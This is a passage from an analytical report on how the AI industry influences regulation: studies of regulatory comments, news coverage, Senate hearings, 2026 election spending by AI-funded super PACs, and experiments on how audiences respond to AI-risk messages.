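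None of the 11 types is a claim that the science of AI risk is unsettled. The closest is the argument that governments should let AI mature before they regulate it, which appeared only rarely. People who make this argument want governments to wait for the technology to develop, not for evidence about its dangers. Another rare argument is that lawmakers do not understand the technology well enough to write good rules. This resembles Lofgren's worry about immature safety tests, but it concerns lawmakers' knowledge rather than scientists'.

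Two of the 27 mechanisms concern evidence more directly. AIAL uses "undermining risks/harms" for companies that ignore, hide or play down harm, and "speculative studies" for the use of research that falls below ordinary scientific standards. Neither label is limited to scientific doubt. "Undermining risks/harms" could cover both a company that concealed a known defect and one that sincerely called a risk unproven, so a high count for that label would not show that companies often appeal to uncertainty.

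A sample of this kind can show that people make an argument and roughly how often reporters mention it. If none of 75 randomly chosen articles contained an appeal to scientific uncertainty, one could be fairly confident that fewer than about 4% of similar Reuters reports did. That is well below the 13% of the Reuters sample in which AIAL found the claim about innovation. However, the group merged similar arguments into broader types, so it may have counted a few appeals to uncertainty as another type. The leading arguments also appeared at rates too similar to show which is most common.

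The labels depend on judgment. Two members of the group read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They then agreed on a final list by discussing their differences, which can correct oversights but cannot remove an assumption that both readers share. AIAL's members were looking for capture and consider it an emergency, and they found it in 89 of the 100 articles. Readers more sympathetic to the industry might have called some of the same events ordinary disagreement over a law.

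News reports also leave out much of the debate. A reporter can explain in a sentence that a company thinks a rule will cost jobs, but needs several paragraphs to explain a dispute over marginal risk. At a summit where governments compete for investment, people will naturally talk about competitiveness. Reporters also quote companies more than their critics. According to research that AIAL cites, 67% of the quotations in the New York Times's coverage of AI came from technology companies and 6% from civil society groups.

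Governments make these arguments too. In eight articles, AIAL found both an appeal to competitiveness and a government adopting the industry's way of describing an issue. AIAL regards this as a sign of capture, but a minister worried about economic growth may have reached the same view independently. AIAL does not claim to show what caused any policy or test whether the arguments are true, and some European rules may be as cumbersome as companies say.

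### Arguments in Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages of a few lines each into themes and looked for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses expressed and senators then repeated.

Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and at one point counts ten industry representatives out of sixteen. But her appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them solely in the technology industry and five more with some past or partial connection to it. The others were academics, media executives and a state official. One of the five was Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so a connection to the industry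 did not mean that a witness argued for its position.

Leach found that witnesses and senators shared the beliefs that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies had to lead it to protect American values and interests. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image at another hearing. Senator Chris Coons worried about how to promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy, because China wanted its own AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

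Uncertainty about AI's benefits disappeared most easily in these hearings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company hoped its tools would one day help to address climate change and cure cancer, but that its current systems could not do so. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach concludes that senators often dropped the industry's qualifications and treated its hopes as proven.

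Leach's examples only partly support this. Nothing shows that Blumenthal was repeating Altman, and one of the other uses he mentioned, screening X-rays, is far less speculative. Leach also quotes Senator Dick Durbin, who kept the word "potential" and said that drug companies "could" use the technology. Still, she has noticed that claims about AI's benefits can also lack strong evidence, which arguments about evidence often overlook. At one hearing Stuart Russell estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and according to Leach he did not explain how he reached the figure. Anyone who wants strong evidence of AI's dangers before regulating should want similar evidence for benefits on this scale before citing them as a reason not to regulate.

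People who hold the three shared beliefs can also take the dangers seriously. Altman told the senators he feared that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. When he discussed the experts who wanted a pause, he said he did not think it would happen and compared AI development to a gold rush, but he did not say that their evidence was weak. Someone who believes that nobody can stop a technology, or that a rival country will build it anyway, can reject a pause without questioning the research on its risks.

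Leach worked alone and reports themes and examples without saying how often each occurred. She was also looking for signs of industry influence, so she may have passed over exchanges about the quality of the evidence. The hearings covered journalism and election deepfakes as well as advanced AI, and all took place in one subcommittee. Her analysis is good evidence that some senators and company witnesses talked about AI in similar ways, but weak evidence that the senators learned to do so from the companies, since ideas about technological progress and rivalry with China were common in Washington long before these hearings.

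### Influence that does not appear in public arguments

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts how the industry influences AI policy in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which includes promoting arguments against regulation and steering officials toward some problems and away from others. Thirteen named advocacy, such as companies and trade associations promoting their views. Ten named academic capture, meaning influence over researchers, and nine named information management. Seven named the media, and seven named officials' deference to people of high status.

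These figures describe what experts believe, not what companies do. With only 17 interviews, the difference between ten experts and nine is too small to be meaningful. But experts can describe private meetings and long relationships that no reporter wrote about. The interviews also suggest that influence over knowledge may matter more than public arguments about science indicate. A company that helps decide which questions researchers study, or which tests count as standard, has less need to dispute the results later.

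The concern about researchers is older than the current debate over advanced AI. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared how large technology companies fund academics with how tobacco companies did. According to AIAL's summary of the argument, a company that sponsors research and conferences can appear responsible, influence events and decisions, and find academics who may be useful to it. In 2025, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues described other ways companies can distort research, such as publishing only some of their internal studies, choosing biased study designs, obstructing independent researchers and being selective about collaborators.

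A list of methods does not show how often companies use them, but academic funding does affect how to read the counts of comments. Tran and colleagues classified commenters by organisation, so a professor whose laboratory depends on a technology company counts as a university commenter. The universities' long lists of research therefore do not prove independence from industry. An agency that wants to know about such ties has to ask commenters, as the dispute over affiliations in the article by Bommasani and colleagues showed.

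### Disputed science beside cost and competition

| Study | Material | What the researchers recorded | Leading results | Place of disputed science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | 2,664 comments to US agencies | Sources cited | Businesses cite less than other organisations | Not recorded |
| AIAL | 100 news articles | Signs of capture and arguments for it | Innovation, red tape and national interest | None of 11 recurring arguments |
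| Leach | Six Senate hearings | Beliefs that witnesses and senators shared | Benefits, inevitability and national rivalry | None of three themes |
| Wei and colleagues | 17 interviews | Channels of influence | Agenda-setting and advocacy | Closest are academic capture (10 experts) and information management (9) |

Disputed science appears to be a minor argument in the overall public debate about AI regulation. AIAL, Leach, and Carvão and colleagues studied different material, and all found that companies appealed to national leadership and the freedom to innovate. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of the studies, although AIAL and Leach both began by suspecting industry influence and may have overlooked some of the same things.

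Doubt may matter much more when a bill deals specifically with advanced AI risk. Many of the articles in AIAL's sample were about competition, privacy or copyright law, where opponents of a bill would have little reason to raise doubts about what a future model could do. Opponents of SB 1047 had to address the likelihood of catastrophic harm.

An argument about cost can have the same effect as an argument about evidence. In the earlier example, a rule that cost $1.5 billion a year was worth having if the probability of the danger was above 37.5%. Suppose a legislator puts that probability at 60%. A lobbyist could try to persuade her that it is really 30%, which would mean arguing with scientists. Or he could persuade her that the rule will cost $3 billion a year, which would raise the threshold to 75%. Either argument would lead her to vote against the rule, but after the second she would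 still believe that the danger is more likely than not.

This may help to explain why companies talk so much about innovation. Legislators are used to hearing about jobs and investment, and companies that focus on these avoid comparison with the tobacco industry. But a claim that a rule will stifle innovation is also a forecast, and often an uncertain one. A legislator who asks for proof of a danger but accepts a forecast of lost innovation without question is holding the two claims to different standards of evidence, and that difference may decide her vote.

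Researchers could test more directly how much doubt matters. They could hide the organisations' names in the comments on a few dockets about frontier models, then have readers record which policy each comment supports and every reason it gives. The readers would need to distinguish claims that a danger is unlikely from claims that nobody has measured it, and to record the same reasons when supporters of regulation use them. Tran and colleagues have assembled many of the comments, but nobody has published a count of this kind for advanced AI risk.

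## Election spending and advertising in 2026

The studies of comments, news reports and hearings leave out campaign advertisements, which reach people who don't read regulatory filings. The November 2026 elections were the first US national elections in which large groups funded by the AI industry campaigned on both sides of the debate over regulation. These groups mostly campaigned on other issues, such as immigration, jobs and loyalty to Donald Trump. In the advertisements that reporters have quoted, no group told voters that the science of AI risk is uncertain.

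### The groups and their donors

Leading the Future, the biggest network, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national AI law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The network has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that it also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

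Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into the 2024 congressional races. They backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. They also spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two strategists, also works for Fairshake.

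Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants stronger safeguards and would let states keep their own AI laws. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the related nonprofit, Public First Action. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others set AI policy (WYSU, 2026). Public First Action later reported raising $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News.

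The two networks are only roughly proxies for OpenAI and Anthropic, though reporters often treat them that way. Both companies say they are independent of the networks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Brockman's gift was personal and that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. The company's gift may still have helped the campaigns indirectly, by paying for the nonprofit's other work and leaving more of the other donors' money for candidates. The public cannot check this, because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

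A third group, Guardrails Alliance, appeared in June 2026 to oppose candidates the AI industry supports. Meta concentrated on state elections and planned to put $45 million into a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into another for California. By August, more than $20 million of AI money had gone to state races, mostly from Meta and Google, according to a campaign group's figures in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

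### Why the totals differ

Super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) what they spend for or against each federal candidate. Stan cites a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats from the writer Molly White's tracker, which uses these filings. A Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, a total of at least $117 million.

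The $63 million is Public First's own figure. Such figures can include issue advertisements, gifts to other committees and spending on state races, none of which belongs in a count of spending on federal candidates. For example, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. The $79 million is therefore the better guide to what AI super PACs spent on candidates for Congress, though it leaves out most of Meta's spending.

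Leading the Future said that it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the FEC, according to HR NEWS. Money in other parts of its network may account for some of the difference. FEC records also give an incomplete picture of where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

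Reports give three figures for spending in the South Carolina Senate race, where the network supported the Republican, Darline Graham. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives over $2 million for American Mission alone. Bloomberg gives more than $4.1 million, a minimum possibly based on earlier filings, so it does not contradict Stan's figure of $4.8 million. Stan's figure combines spending by two committees, which UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* identifies as American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to the network. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, instead attribute the whole $4.8 million to Building the Future and its two arms.

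Most of the money went to primaries, in which voters choose each party's candidate. Sledge analyzed FEC records and found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on them. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. In a district that one party always wins, spending on that party's primary is a cheap way to gain influence, because the winner is almost certain to enter Congress.

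### What the advertisements said

Leading the Future planned to focus on issues voters already cared about, including economic opportunity and immigration, even if its advertisements never mentioned AI. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, told the Los Angeles Times that the group was trying "to be helpful in a campaign" instead of always discussing its own issue.

Public opinion gave it good reason to do so. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if they slowed AI development. An advertisement calling the dangers unproven would have gone against the views of most of its audience.

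The table sorts the wording that reporters quoted from seven advertisements and mailings.

| Advertisement | Network | Quoted wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | "MAGA warrior"; technology investment to "defeat China" | Party loyalty and China |
| For Jessica Steinmann, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | "promote and advance American innovation" | Innovation, policing and the cost of living |
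| For Celeste Maloy, Republican, Utah | Public First | Trump says she "will never let you down" | Unrelated to AI |
| For Val Hoyle, Democrat, Oregon | One of the two | "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs" | Unrelated to AI |
| Against Bores, by mail and text | Leading the Future | "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE" | Immigration |
| Against Bores | Leading the Future | "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" | Child safety and his past supporters |
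| For Bores | Public First | He saw "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" | Danger and regulation |

Most of these quotations come from the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) and Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026). Both report that most of the advertisements from Public First and its rival did not mention AI. The advertisement for Maloy in Utah, for example, did not mention that its sponsors wanted stricter AI rules.

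Two of the seven ads mention the dangers of AI, and neither describes them as uncertain. The ad for Bores presents the danger as something he "saw", without saying how likely it is. The ad against him comes from a group that opposes most of the rules he supports. In it, the group takes for granted that children need AI safety and questions only whether Bores is the right person to provide it. To suggest that he is not, the group cites $100,000 that a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, spent on him in 2022.

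The group's strategists gave the press a different argument. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes them saying that Bores's legislation would "handcuff" the whole country's ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation. Like most of the arguments in AIAL's collection of news articles, this one is about the downsides of regulation, and it too doesn't involve the science.

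Seven advertisements are a small and unrepresentative sample. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, started a library of advertisements in June that held more than 175 by August. The group warns in *Elections 2026* (2026) that it cannot collect every digital advertisement. But a reporter writing about AI money would have had good reason to quote an advertisement that dismissed AI risk as unproven, so such advertisements are unlikely to have been common on television. They would have been easier to miss among targeted online advertisements, or among those that the nonprofits ran about AI policy in general. Someone could check this by reading the whole library and sorting it as the table does.

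### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores, a computer engineer and member of the New York State Assembly, ran for the Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up. Few candidates anywhere had made advanced AI risk so central to a campaign. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law requiring large AI developers to disclose their safety plans and report incidents. His platform included independent safety tests for frontier models and contingency plans, with a possible "kill switch" if development became catastrophic.

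Leading the Future made Bores its first target in November 2025. The district is heavily Democratic, and the group's advertisements attacked him from the left. He had once worked for Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and the mailings accused him of hypocrisy. Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He added that one of Palantir's founders, Joe Lonsdale, was a donor to Leading the Future.

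The group had spent $1.1 million on the race by February and more than $8 million by the end. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* puts spending by Bores's supporters above $19 million. More than $13 million came from Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC, $3.3 million from You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funded, and $2.5 million from Dream NYC, whose backers included AI workers. Guardrails Alliance added $285,000 on June 18, five days before the vote, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures* (2026).

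Stan and Bloomberg put Public First's share at about $15 million, nearly $2 million more than Transformer does. Some of the difference may come from how committees report their spending. Tech Influence Watch lists six digital advertising purchases of exactly $294,142 on June 15 and 17. If some of these are repeated reports of the same purchase, careful people could easily reach different totals.

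Bores lost on June 23. With 87% of the votes counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, had 39%. Transformer gives several reasons why the effect of the AI industry's money is hard to isolate, although the industry could call his defeat a victory. Lasher was the favourite from the start. He was Nadler's protégé, had endorsements from Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and received at least $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

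The attacks also brought Bores attention and money. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noted at the time that Bores had not been close to being the frontrunner when the group chose him as a target, and that becoming its first enemy helped his campaign. On Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, his chance of winning rose from 10% when the attacks began to 31% the day before the vote, while Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%. The other candidates' combined chance fell from 29% to about 1%, and Bores gained three-quarters of what they lost. He also gained in the polls, from nine points behind in April to within four points, or ahead, in May.

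None of this shows that the attacks backfired. Bores might have risen further without them, or his supporters' $19 million might have cancelled out their effect. His supporters would probably not have spent most of that money if nobody had attacked him, so subtracting one side's spending from the other's doesn't measure the attacks' effect. Measuring it would require knowing how Bores would have done if Leading the Future had ignored him.

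Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and supported a national moratorium on building data centres, so the result was not a vote against AI regulation either. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from them.

### The November results

By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed (85%) won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. A lobbyist could use these success rates to tell a member of Congress that the industry's support is worth having.

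The comparison is weak evidence about influence because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Hypothetical odds can reproduce both groups' results even if their money had no effect. A group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 30% chance should expect about 42 winners out of 48. A group that supports eight candidates who each have a 95% chance and nine who each have a 30% chance should expect about 10 winners out of 17.

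Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future did badly in the riskier races. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, each backed by more than $500,000 from American Mission, also lost.

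These defeats are also weak evidence that AI money repels voters. Democrats did well across the country, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First's Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Republicans backed by his own group also lost close races.

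A fairer test would compare each result with what forecasters expected before the groups spent their money. White's *Election results* partly does this by separating competitive races from safe ones. Her figures, which combine AI and cryptocurrency money, also show that the groups' success rate depends on whether one counts seats or dollars. In an election-night snapshot, the groups had achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of their primary money had gone to the winning side, because the few races they lost were expensive.

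A group that helps a candidate win cannot be sure of that candidate's vote on AI policy. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates who gained most from Leading the Future's spending, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI could cure cancer or "destroy our kids". Byron Donalds, whom the group helped in Florida's race for governor, came out in favour of state AI regulation. On the other side, Wiener won his seat and will be able to propose national versions of the rules he wrote for California.

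### What voters told the exit polls

Bloomberg reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI "will harm society more than it will help". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters in its exit poll also saw AI "doing more harm than good". AI data centres were "a major factor" for over half of them, though not the most important issue. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre in their community, but those Republicans still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

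The Daily Caller News Foundation gives a more exact figure, 56%, for voters who called "AI and data centers" either "crucial" or "a major factor". CBS's phrase is "AI data centers". The difference matters because someone who worries about electricity bills and water can call data centres a major factor without having an opinion about AI. A campaigner who quotes the 56% as the share of voters moved by AI risk misstates what the poll measured.

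A voter who expects more harm than good may be thinking of lost jobs, chatbots that harm children or human extinction, so the other result does not measure concern about catastrophe either. The polls also do not show how sure people were, or whether they thought scientists agreed. The NBC and CBS figures may come from the same poll. CBS News said that the two networks and several other news organisations shared a single poll by the research company SSRS for the 2025 elections. If they did so again, the agreement between their figures is little extra evidence.

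The results help to explain why the industry's advertisements avoided AI. Sledge quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who thinks the companies underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems they had not asked for. Some winning candidates raised the subject themselves. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that the AI they are creating "risks human extinction". He used the companies' own warnings as an accusation against them, which did not require any estimate of how likely extinction is.

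### Whether doubt works out of voters' sight

On this evidence, AI-funded groups said almost nothing to voters about scientific uncertainty, but politicians have clearly used it in arguments with each other. Zoe Lofgren relied on it in her letters against SB 1047 in August 2024, a year before the super PAC Leading the Future existed, so doubt about AI risk reached legislators without help from super PACs.

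CNBC (2026) describes the election spending as a bet that it will let AI companies influence bills in Congress. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying away from AI safety. If Haworth is right, the $8 million spent against Bores was meant to influence other politicians as much as Manhattan voters, and it could succeed even if it changed no votes in his district. Leading the Future would not need to intimidate many lawmakers to stop legislation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it.

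Fear of this kind could change how a legislator votes without changing what she believes. She might favour a rule but vote against it to avoid being targeted as Bores was, and use scientific uncertainty as her excuse. Saying "the evidence is not strong enough yet" would sound better than admitting she was afraid of the advertisements. This is a guess, and nobody has documented a case.

The election may also have weakened the threat. Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's spending. One way to test whether the spending influences legislators is to compare the reasons they give for their votes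 on AI before and after a group spends money in their districts. If more of them call the evidence weak afterward, although the research has not changed, the money is a more likely explanation than the science.

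## How audiences and legislators respond to uncertainty

The campaigns of 2026 hardly mentioned scientific uncertainty, so their results cannot show whether it would have changed anyone's mind. Experiments provide better evidence. Researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups and ask them the same questions, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the messages. A message can change what people believe about a danger, how much they trust the messenger, which policies they support and, for legislators, how they vote, but a change in one does not guarantee a change in the next.

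Researchers have tested how people respond to warnings about AI, forecasts of when it will arrive and stories about its effects. But they do not seem to have told people how far experts agree about AI risk and then measured their support for regulation in any experiment from 2025 or 2026. The best evidence on the effect of telling people about expert agreement comes from other subjects, such as the environment.

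### Warnings and belief

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants, all but 1,500 of them in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in style.

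The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. Participants in the third study still thought existential catastrophes were less likely than present harms, and expected the two to be about equally significant if they happened.

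Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. The best evidence for distraction came from the second study, in which the existential headlines lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false alarms on average even if none of the effects existed. After they corrected for this, the result was just short of statistical significance, and the effect did not appear in the larger third study.

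The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper says that these narratives "do not distract", but the text says more carefully that the two "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and says the claim of distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more exact, counting the finding as evidence against distraction in individual readers but noting that the effects on funding, institutional agendas and regulators' attention remain open questions.

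Campaign consultants have also concluded that it is better to start with present harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who reacted to messages about AI risk in July and August. The firm recommends first discussing problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then the Hugging Face break-in, and finally future catastrophes. The audience then hears the most uncertain claims last, after agreeing with several that are easier to check. Focus groups can help find such a sequence, but without random assignment they cannot show how much it changes opinions.

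A public event at Harvard in March 2026 may also have changed opinions. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then spent about 48 minutes in discussion with the audience and Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

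Kestin and Soares calculate that these results are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if rises and falls were equally likely. This ratio is somewhat too large because they chose the best-fitting tendency after seeing the data, and it doesn't show what caused the changes. The survey had no control group, about half the audience is missing from the comparison, and people who have just heard a speaker may lean toward his answer. The audience was also unusual, since the median AI researcher had answered 5% to a similar question in 2023.

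The share of the audience who felt very or completely sure of their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had known little. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity. But an hour of argument doesn't provide new measurements, and a newcomer who learned how widely experts' estimates vary might reasonably have become less sure. A campaign that asks people to act despite uncertainty may succeed partly by making them feel less uncertain.

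People who already know the subject seem harder to persuade, although the evidence is thin. Field's experts barely changed their views after reading Stuart Russell's summary of the fears about AI, an older essay by Bill Joy on technological dangers, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. But only about 28 experts read each text, probably too few to detect an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

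### From belief to policy support

People can become more worried without wanting different policies. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment on 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They gave each of three groups a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060) for job losses caused by "transformative AI", and compared them with a control group. Taken together, the three messages made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change their support for policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

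The date made little difference, though two public accounts of the study describe small effects in opposite directions. According to the abstract, earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, which places the survey in March 2024, suggests that people were slightly less dismissive when given the most distant date.

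If people react to forecasts of catastrophe as they did to forecasts of job loss, the dispute over when advanced AI will arrive matters less for public opinion than for forecasters. But unemployment is familiar, and many people already have political views about it. A predicted date may influence them more when they have never thought about the danger.

Surveys of officials also show that people can agree about risks but disagree about rules. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) polled 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats and Republicans expected mostly similar effects from AI, but Democrats supported more of the proposed policies. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought the government should regulate AI.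 A lobbyist might therefore change a Republican official's estimate of the danger without changing the official's view of a rule.

These officials supported regulation despite their uncertainty. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict, and 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Yet support for regulation rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. If the 52% figure held in 2023, at least 26% of the officials both felt inadequately informed and supported regulation. However, they were endorsing a principle, which is easier to do under uncertainty than voting for a particular expensive rule.

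Members of the public who see more risk in AI tend to want more regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a nationally representative American survey from 2023, these people were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. Support was also higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies. These are correlations, so they do not show that raising someone's estimate of the risk would raise their support. For example, someone's dislike of technology companies might lead them both to see AI as dangerous and to want to restrict it.

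People may also judge a proposed rule by what the law already does. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether respondents thought existing EU rules were adequate. If that relationship is causal, a company could reduce support for a new law by persuading people that the current law is enough, without disputing any science.

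The wording of a question can make a much larger difference than these messages did. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that 66% of the public agreed that governments should immediately regulate AI systems that have experiences of their own, but only 31% agreed with banning them. AI researchers were more reluctant, with 41% in favour of immediate regulation and 66% against a ban. A politician who reports that the public wants "action" on such systems could mean either policy, although regulation has more than twice as much public support as a ban.

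Support for a ban also varies between surveys. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that 69% of American adults supported banning sentient AI in 2023, and that 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. "Sentient" means capable of positive and negative experiences, so the 69% figure concerns nearly the same kind of system as the survey that found 31% support. In that survey, 41% opposed a ban and 28% took neither side. Even if all of that 28% had supported a ban, the total would have been only 59%, so undecided people cannot account for the whole gap. The surveys had different samples and wording, and it is not possible to tell from the totals alone which mattered more.

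Audiences respond differently even to identical wording. Kestin and Soares compare three groups that were asked, in the words of the Center for AI Safety's statement, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement was 70% among US voters in 2023, about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93% among people attending a talk by Soares, who were asked before he spoke.

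Poll results also depend on whether respondents can say they are unsure. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of American adults thought AI development was too fast, 2.5% thought it was too slow, and 19% were uncertain. A poll without an "uncertain" option would have recorded some of that 19% as having an opinion.

### Disagreement among experts

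The tobacco companies tried to make scientists look divided. Research in other fields helps explain how that impression can form and what effect it may have.

Scientists who admit uncertainty may lose less public trust than they sometimes fear. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. People read facts on subjects such as global warming and immigration, either with no statement of uncertainty or with the uncertainty given as a numerical range or in words. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

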